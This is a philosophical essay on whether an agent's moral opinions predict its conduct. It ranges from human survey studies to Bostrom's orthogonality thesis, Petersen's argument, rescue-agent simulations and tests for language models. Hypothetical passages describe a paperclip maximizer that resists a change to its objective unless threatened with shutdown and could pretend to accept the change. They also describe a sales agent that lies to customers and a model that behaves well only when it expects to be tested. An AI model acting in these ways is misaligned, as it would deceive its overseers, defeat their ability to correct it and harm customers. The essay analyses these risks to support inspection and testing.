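When Bob asks Alice about her morality, she may describe the theory she would like to hold, or the one her friends would admire. Bostyn and his colleagues mention the related possibility that people answer imaginary dilemmas partly to signal their virtue. Alice may also be sincere but wrong about what she would do, because she has never been in a situation like the one Bob describes.

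People's reports of their own conduct can mislead in the same way. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer note that people who call themselves vegetarians avoid meat less consistently than one might expect, perhaps because some use the word for what they aspire to be. This is a particular problem for research on whether people act on their moral opinions, because someone who has just said that eating meat is wrong has a motive to forget eating it the day before, while someone who sees nothing wrong with it does not. A survey could therefore show that opinions match conduct even if both groups ate the same amount of meat.

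Schwitzgebel (2010) describes how he and Rust tested respondents' honesty by comparing some of their survey answers with independent evidence of what they had done. The clearest example is Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), *Ethicists’ and Nonethicists’ Responsiveness to Student E-mails*, which found that between 83 and 85 per cent of professors in each of three groups thought it morally bad not to answer students' e-mails consistently. A similarly large majority claimed to answer at least 95 per cent of them. The researchers then sent professors three e-mails that appeared to come from students. Professors who took the duty more seriously had claimed to answer more of their e-mails, especially among ethicists. But in all three groups, a professor's opinion about the duty did not significantly predict whether she replied.

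## Predicting artificial agents

The designers of an artificial agent can, at least in principle, decide how much weight morality will have in its choices, whereas nobody chose how much the professors' moral opinions would influence their conduct. The designers can even give morality no weight, as in the paperclip maximizer from the LessWrong exchange, which has a fixed objective and ranks its options only by the expected number of paperclips. It can't be weak-willed, because it always does whatever it ranks highest.

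### What the paperclip maximizer does with a moral truth

Suppose the maximizer runs a factory and needs metal. It can buy wire, which will make 700 boxes of paperclips, or take the bicycles outside the railway station. The bicycles will make 1,000 boxes if the town lets the factory stay open, but 200 if it closes the factory. The maximizer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of closure, so it expects 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 200 = 840 boxes from the bicycles and plans to take them. Then it learns that taking them would be wrong.

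1. It adds this to its beliefs.
2. It works out whether the new belief is evidence about anything that affects the number of paperclips. People often resist when somebody wrongs them, so it raises the probability of closure to 60 per cent.
3. It recalculates, and now expects 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 200 = 520 boxes from the bicycles.
4. It buys the wire.

The maximizer still ranks 1,000 boxes above 700 and 700 above 200. Only its forecast of what people will do has changed, though an observer might think it had a conscience. It would have bought the wire even if it had learned only that the townspeople *believed* taking the bicycles was wrong. If the whole town went on holiday and the chance of closure fell to 5 per cent, it would expect 960 boxes from the bicycles and take them, still believing that this was wrong.

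Someone trying to predict what the maximizer will do needs to know what the townspeople think is wrong, because its choice depends on how they will react. He doesn't need to know whether the maximizer really believes that interfering with the bicycles is wrong. An internalist may deny that it does, since the belief gives it no motivation to leave the bicycles alone.

### The orthogonality thesis

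Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that such agents could be extremely intelligent. His *orthogonality thesis* is that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals could be. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent could use this skill to count the grains of sand on a beach or calculate digits of pi forever.

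The thesis allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also covers only which agents are possible, so it doesn't imply that anyone is likely to build a paperclip maximizer, or that designers could easily give a machine any goal they liked.

If intelligence doesn't determine an agent's goals, we need another way to predict them, and Bostrom suggests three. If competent designers gave the agent a stable goal, we can expect it to pursue it. If somebody made the agent by copying a human brain, it may have inherited that person's motives, though the copying or later enhancements could have corrupted them. And some things, such as remaining in operation, are useful for almost any goal, so we can expect a very intelligent agent to seek them even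 if we know almost nothing about its final goals.

### Whether the maximizer would replace its objective

An agent usually has reason to preserve its present goals. Omohundro (2007) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all self-improving systems will have a "drive" to protect their utility functions, the scores by which they rank outcomes, from modification. Bostrom agrees with the idea but finds the word "drive" misleading, because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. We wouldn't normally say that people have a drive to fill in their tax returns, although most have good reason to do so. Bostrom calls the preservation of final goals "goal-content integrity", and argues for it on the grounds that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later.

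Suppose an engineer offers to replace the maximizer's objective with that of doing what is right. The maximizer predicts these results:

| Choice | Paperclips (millions) | Moral value of its conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old objective | 100 | 0 |
| Adopt the new one | 5 | 90 |

The maximizer can accept every number in the table, including the 90. But it chooses by its present objective, so it compares 100 with 5 and declines the change. If it did adopt the new objective, it would then judge by the last column that the change was good, but that approval would not increase the number of paperclips. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) has a similar example of a chess robot that resists a change that would make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

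A threat can change the calculation. Suppose that if the maximizer refuses to change, the engineers will shut it down with probability p, in which case it will make no paperclips. Its expected output from refusing is then 100 × (1 − p) million. If they offer a compromise objective, to make as many paperclips as possible without harming anyone, and this would yield 60 million, it will accept when p is above 0.4. It will accept the purely moral objective only when p is above 0.95. *Rational agents have universal drives* mentions similar bargains. A very poor system might accept payment to adopt the goal of promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated military system would prefer a change that preserved some of its goals to complete destruction.

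A maximizer that says it accepts the compromise may not have really changed. If it could pretend to change with only a 10 per cent chance of being discovered and shut down, pretending would yield an expected 90 million paperclips, compared with 60 million from the compromise. The engineers therefore need to be able to inspect its objective.

Bostrom thinks an agent may change its final goals on purpose in four kinds of case, and inspection matters in one of them. An agent might miss good deals because potential partners don't trust it to keep its side, so it could make honouring its commitments a final goal and let the partners verify that it had. It might also change its goals because other agents have preferences about what those goals are, or because part of its objective takes too many resources to store. For instance, suppose a paperclip maximizer's goal includes a long clause about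 how to count paperclips in zero gravity. If storing the clause uses resources that could make three paperclips, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the clause will affect the total by 500, its expected benefit is only half a paperclip, so the maximizer should delete it.

The agent does not change in any of these three cases because it has learned that its goals are bad. The fourth case comes closer, since an agent may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming motivated by compassion. Learning more about compassion could then lead it to change what it aims at, but it would do so because its original objective included something like a higher-order preference, which the paperclip maximizer lacks.

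The argument for preservation also assumes that the agent's objective concerns the future. A chess program whose only objective was to win the current game would have no reason to prevent engineers from changing that objective once the game was over.

### An agent whose objective is to do what is right

Suppose a different agent runs the factory, with the fixed objective of doing whatever is right. It aims at what is right *de dicto*, like the woman who wants to do the right thing by her father before she knows what that is. Some of the bicycles look abandoned, and the agent isn't sure whether taking them would be wrong. It assigns a value of 10 to taking them if this is permissible, since paperclips are useful, and −50 if it is wrong. It assigns 0 to buying wire either way.

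| Probability that taking the bicycles is wrong | Expected value of taking them | Expected value of buying wire |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 50 = −44 | 0 |

If the agent thinks there is a 10 per cent probability that people keep their rights over things they have neglected, it takes the bicycles. If it then reads a good argument for that claim and raises the probability to 90 per cent, it buys wire instead. Its objective is still to do what is right, but it now prefers leaving the bicycles alone to taking them, even if nobody would ever find out. It would make the same choice in an empty town, because its calculation doesn't include the chance of being caught.

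*Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) discusses objectives like this one among the values with which people might align an AI system's behaviour. Some candidates are psychological, such as what people actually prefer. Others specify a moral value directly, such as being beneficial to all sentient beings. An "indirect normative target" specifies the values only by a description, such as whatever values the true moral theory endorses. The AI system then has to work out what those values are, which is attractive if the designers don't trust their own moral views, though many moral notions are hard to formalize or measure.

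It also makes the machine harder to predict, because its behaviour depends on philosophical conclusions it hasn't reached yet. Dale and Saad are particularly interested in evolutionary debunking arguments, which use the evolutionary origins of our values to cast doubt on them. They compare these values to a belief you got from a pill. If you learn that the pill was designed to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, you should no longer trust that belief, though it could still be true by coincidence. Likewise, if natural selection shaped our values without tracking moral truth, we seem to lose our reason for trusting them.

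Some versions of the argument are about particular values. Dale and Saad report that Joshua Greene thinks deontological values are less justified than consequentialist ones, and that François Jaquet argues against values that come from a tendency to favour our own species. Suppose a company builds an agent to do what is right and expects it to observe the usual constraints. If Greene's argument convinced the agent, whether or not it is sound, the agent might stop treating those constraints as binding even though its objective hadn't changed.

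A more ambitious argument concludes that all our values are deeply mistaken and cannot be corrected. An agent that accepted this conclusion would still aim to do what is right but would have no idea which acts were right. Its designers could hardly predict what it would do next unless they had given it separate instructions for this situation.

### The argument that moral facts would motivate it

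Some people think that a machine clever enough to outwit everyone would also be clever enough to see that paperclips aren't worth much. Their argument could go like this.

1. There are moral facts.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would discover them.
3. Anyone who fully understands a moral fact has some motivation to act on it.
4. In a sufficiently intelligent agent, this motivation would prevail over all others.
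5. So a sufficiently intelligent agent would act morally, whatever its original objective was.

The second premise has some appeal. The maximizer would need a great deal of mathematics, much of which nobody can check by observation, and it would be strange if its general ability to reason stopped working when it came to ethics. The third premise is a form of internalism, and the fourth goes further than most internalists do.

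None of Bostrom's replies requires him to deny that there are moral facts. He notes that the Humean theory of motivation would rule out the third premise, but he doesn't rely on it. The agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override any moral motivation, which would make the fourth premise false. It might also be highly intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that are supposed to motivate it.

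Bostrom's main reply to internalists is that full understanding of moral facts may require some faculty other than intelligence. He uses Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over much milder pain on Wednesday, though he knows that when Tuesday comes he will mind it as much as anyone would. Parfit considered this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but says the man could still be excellent at planning. Similarly, an agent could be superb at finding means to its ends but lack the faculty needed to understand a moral fact fully.

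This is a good defence of the orthogonality thesis, but it succeeds partly because it defines intelligence narrowly. An opponent can reply that engineers will want machines that reason well about everything, and that such machines may have the other faculty too. That would only make the second premise more plausible. The idle worker seems to have understood his obligation perfectly well, but he stayed on the forum. If the opponent insists that nobody fully understands a moral fact without acting on it, we can't tell whether a machine fully understands one until we see what it does, which is too late for a prediction.

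Bostrom also suggests that a machine might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs or desires. This reply is less persuasive, because he counts finding means to ends as part of intelligence, and it is hard to see how a machine could have an end without something that works like a desire.

### Petersen's argument

Petersen (2016) argues in *Superintelligence as superethical* that a superintelligence, an agent far more intelligent than any human, would probably be ethical if it had to learn its goals. He doesn't assume that moral facts motivate anyone, and he tries to rely mostly on claims that Bostrom accepts.

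1. Nobody can write a final goal of any real complexity into a machine in advance.
2. So a superintelligence with a complex goal must learn what that goal is.
3. It can do this only by looking for coherence among its beliefs and the goals it might have.
4. A coherent agent's plans must fit with the goals of its future selves.
5. For software that can copy and rewrite itself, there is no sharp line between a future self and a separate successor with the same goal.
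6. Nor is there a sharp line between the agent and its predecessors, who include its human designers, or between the designers and other people.
7. So it will look for a goal that coheres with everyone's goals.
8. Reasoning of this kind is ethical reasoning.

Petersen supports the first premise by asking what counts as a paperclip. Staples might count, or clips only 20 nanometres long, or clips in a computer simulation. An especially important question is whether a clip counts if nobody could ever use it, because the maximizer has turned all the paper and people into more clips. If paperclips have to be potentially useful, the maximizer is much less dangerous.

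The third premise is Petersen's answer to a problem about learning final goals. An agent that changes its goal for a reason seems to have had a deeper goal all along, while one that changes it for no reason hasn't learned anything. Petersen thinks coherence can guide the change without itself being a goal. Scrooge, for example, comes to value good cheer more than money. This is hardly different from choosing a new goal, even if we say that he always wanted to be happy and has found a better means, because "happiness" is so vague that he has to decide what it consists in.

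Petersen supports the fourth premise with Hortense, Sharon Street's version of the man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified when the day comes and will try to cancel, so she has to make plans against herself, such as hiring thugs to carry her to the hospital. Petersen thinks she is more like two agents in conflict than one agent with an odd preference. He concludes that a coherent agent has to treat its later selves as partners in a single plan.

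The sixth premise, Petersen's own addition, is the weakest. The maximizer has a reason to make its successors share its goal, because they will then produce more paperclips, but this doesn't give it a reason to share its predecessors' goals. A woman who knows that her father raised her to take over the farm, as his parents had raised him, isn't incoherent if she becomes a dentist. The designers' intentions are good evidence of what they meant by "paperclip", but the agent has a reason to follow those intentions only if its goal already includes doing what the designers meant.

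The last premise is doubtful too. Petersen mentions Allan Gibbard's objection to Korsgaard that a Caligula who wanted to maximize suffering could be perfectly coherent. He could study everyone's goals to frustrate them more efficiently. To derive ethics from coherence, we have to assume that the agent gives other people's goals some positive weight.

Petersen admits that his argument may not apply to simple goals. If someone could specify a paperclip's exact alloy, shape and size, and a machine with the goal of making as many of these paperclips as possible could become superintelligent, then "we would still be in serious trouble." He gives about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. Even if he is right that complex goals require learning, the maximizer in the factory is stipulated to have a simple goal, so his argument doesn't change the prediction that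 it will take the bicycles when the town is empty.

### Rescue agents with moral rules

Engineers have also built much simpler agents whose moral rules are written in their programs. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) compares five agents that drive a simulated rescue vehicle. The vehicle moves on a 20-by-20 grid with five victims, five hazard zones and a place of safety. A user assigns the agent one victim to rescue. The vehicle can hold two victims, and each victim must be picked up within 45 units of time. Entering a hazard zone breaks a moral rule.

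All five agents have the same planning software and start with the same task, but they differ in what can make them depart from that task. The researchers ran each agent through the same 1,000 random scenarios. The last column of the table gives the results when driving through a hazard zone broke the rule but took no extra time.

| Agent | Stops for other victims | Avoids hazard zones | Assigned rescues completed |
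|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | 63.3% |
| Deontic | No | Yes | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Only if it can still save the assigned victim | Yes | 81.1% |

The utilitarian-deontic and dutiful agents share a utilitarian reason to stop for other victims and a deontological ban on entering hazard zones. If we knew only this, we could predict that neither would enter a hazard zone, and neither ever did. But we couldn't predict whether the assigned victim would survive, because that depends on the dutiful agent's extra check. This check represents the agent's commitment to its assignment and doesn't follow from either moral theory, so a forecaster has to learn about it separately, much as Bob had to find out how conscientious Alice was.

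The label "utilitarian" is also a poor guide to results. The utilitarian agent scores a situation by adding 100 points for each victim rescued and 50 for each one on board, then subtracting 100 for each death and further points for time and exposure to hazards. When it notices a waiting victim nearby, it calculates what its score would be just after picking that victim up. If the victim is four safe moves away, the detour gains 50 − 4 = 46 points, so the agent makes the detour. The calculation leaves out anyone who will die later because of the delay. In the researchers' illustration, the agent stops for Sheila, and John, the victim it was sent to save, runs out of time.

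In another set of runs, each move into a hazard zone took six units of time instead of one. The dutiful agent then rescued more victims on average than any of the others, including the utilitarian one. A utilitarian would therefore have reason to prefer the dutiful agent. The utilitarian agent follows a short-sighted decision procedure, and we can infer little from its name about how well it meets the utilitarian criterion.

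The agents' conduct in these runs could also mislead an observer about which was more devoted to its task. The deontic agent completed 81.3 per cent of its assigned rescues and the amoral agent 72.6 per cent, but the amoral agent lost time by driving through hazards. When hazards took no extra time, it completed every assigned rescue, while the deontic agent's rule made it miss nearly a fifth of its own.

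The designers wrote the agents' moral rules by hand for this kind of rescue, so the results show what follows from different combinations of rules, not how much a moral theory influences a system that has learned about it by reading.

### Planning with several moral theories

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that can take account of several moral theories at once. The system's owners, regulators or the people it affects choose the theories and rank them, and two theories may share a rank. The planner can also handle non-moral goals and costs, such as getting a car to its destination.

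In the main example, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have permission to take it. His next delivery is two hours away, and he has a 60 per cent chance of dying in each hour he waits, so his chance of surviving until the delivery is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. If he takes Carla's insulin, there is a 60 per cent chance that both live, a 15 per cent chance that only Hal dies, a 15 per cent chance that only Carla dies, and a 10 per cent chance that both die.

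If each death counts as −10, stealing at once has an expected utility of −5, waiting an hour before stealing has −8, and waiting for the delivery has −8.4. Act utilitarianism therefore favours stealing at once, while a duty not to steal favours waiting for the delivery. On the simplest kind of ranking, a lower theory matters only when the higher ones are indifferent, so whichever of the two ranked higher would decide the case. Predicting the system's choice would therefore require knowing both its theories and their order.

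The planner's actual method also accounts for how a decision would look afterwards. An action is open to complaint if its outcome violates a theory and an alternative would have avoided the violation and was less likely to lead to one. The planner chooses the action with the lowest probability of such a complaint. Suppose a company can either make a beauty product or research a drug with a 50 per cent chance of saving lives. If it makes the beauty product, it can regret missing the chance to save lives, but if it researches the drug and fails, it has no reason to reproach itself, because it knowingly accepted that risk. Someone predicting the planner would therefore need to know how it treats risk as well as which theories it uses.

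### Language models and the cost of acting well

A language model usually has no explicit ranking of outcomes. Its developers train a neural network to predict text, then adjust it so that it more often gives the kinds of response they reward. They may also give it written principles, but these describe how they want it to behave and don't guarantee that it will.

A model's moral theory could be the one it endorses when asked, the one in its developers' principles, or the one that best fits its behaviour, and these may differ. A model trained on human writing has also had much more exposure to what people say about morality than to what they do when nobody is writing it down. If people's opinions are only loosely related to their conduct, a model that has learned to reproduce those opinions may not act on them.

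Training with rewards has a further problem, which Petersen illustrates with a machine that gets a reward whenever its camera shows a big pile of paperclips. The machine may learn to point the camera at photographs of paperclips instead of making any. Similarly, developers who reward a model for responses that sound principled may train it only to sound that way.

Researchers could test whether a model's moral opinions predict its behaviour by asking it, in many separate conversations, whether it would be wrong to delete a colleague's files to finish a job on time. In other conversations, they could give it the job, the files and a deadline. Suppose it calls deletion wrong in 98 per cent of the first set of conversations but deletes the files in 30 per cent of the second. Its opinion would not guarantee good behaviour, but it would still be useful for predicting behaviour if similar models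 that saw nothing wrong with deletion deleted the files 70 per cent of the time.

It would also help to know how easily the model stops behaving well. Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, proposed a test for this using much simpler agents. They imagine someone who volunteers at a charity to impress a date. If the date is sent to work elsewhere and the volunteer stops turning up, we learn something about why he was there. They suggest that an agent that helps for moral reasons should be less likely to stop when helping requires more sacrifice than one that helps for other reasons.

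The researchers trained two agents to gather fruit in a simulated landscape. The tall agent could reach fruit on trees and eat any kind. The short agent could eat only yellow fruit and couldn't reach the fruit on trees, but the tall agent could help by picking a yellow fruit and dropping it. To make the tall agent give up more eating time to help, the researchers separated the red fruit from the yellow fruit with a strip of desert, where there was nothing to eat. They varied the strip's width from 0 to 20, including widths the agents had not met in training.

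The researchers gave three tall agents different degrees of aversion to being better off than their partner. Each agent's reward was

own reward − β × (the amount by which its recent rewards exceeded its partner's),

with nothing subtracted if it was not ahead. For Agent A, β was 0.75, for Agent B 0.5 and for Agent C 0.25. If the tall agent was ahead by 8 points, the subtraction was therefore 6 points for A, 4 for B and 2 for C. As the desert grew, A consistently helped more than B, and C stopped helping altogether.

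Mao and colleagues explain why it would be premature to conclude that A was the most moral. A might persist with whatever it had learned to do, moral or not. Their test requires a comparison with morally neutral behaviour, which they had not yet made, and they doubted that the agents would behave differently if the short agent were removed. The agents also had no moral theory, only a reward that depended partly on somebody else's success, which is closer to sympathy than to a belief about what is right.

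Researchers could adapt the same test for the model with the files by making the honest way of finishing the job take ten minutes, then an hour, then so long that the model misses the deadline. For comparison, they could vary how inconvenient it is to do something morally neutral, such as using the file format the model usually chooses. If the model gives up the format as soon as using it becomes inconvenient but still won't delete the files when refusing means failing at the job, its moral opinion is probably a good guide to what it will do.

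Varying how much a system must give up to behave well is not enough if it behaves well because it expects someone to check. The paperclip maximizer would pass many tests in a crowded town, where people could find out what it did. Testers would also have to vary whether the system has reason to think that anyone will find out, and a system that can tell when it is being tested might behave well only during tests.

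### When a system's moral theory helps to predict it

Suppose three companies use artificial agents to sell used cars, and all three agents say that lying to customers is wrong.

The first agent aims to sell as many cars as possible, and it uses its knowledge of morality to predict which lies will annoy customers. If a buyer is moving abroad and is unlikely to complain, it falsely tells him that the car has never been in an accident. We can predict this lie from the buyer's travel plans but not from the agent's moral opinion.

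The second agent has the same objective and a strict ban on lying. We can predict that it won't say anything false about the accident. But the ban gives it no reason to bring up the accident, and it may talk at length about the new tyres. To predict how it will treat customers, we need to know that it is trying to sell cars and exactly what the ban covers.

The third agent's objective is to do what is right. If it thinks customers are entitled to know about accidents, it will probably mention this one without being asked. Knowing its moral theory in detail is very useful here, as long as the theory doesn't change. If it comes to believe that deceiving the rich is permissible when the profits go to charity, it may start lying to some of its customers while still pursuing the same objective.

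If the car has never been in an accident, all three agents may give the buyer the same truthful answer, so we would learn almost nothing about how they differ from watching that sale. We would learn more from watching them sell a damaged car to a customer who was about to leave the country.
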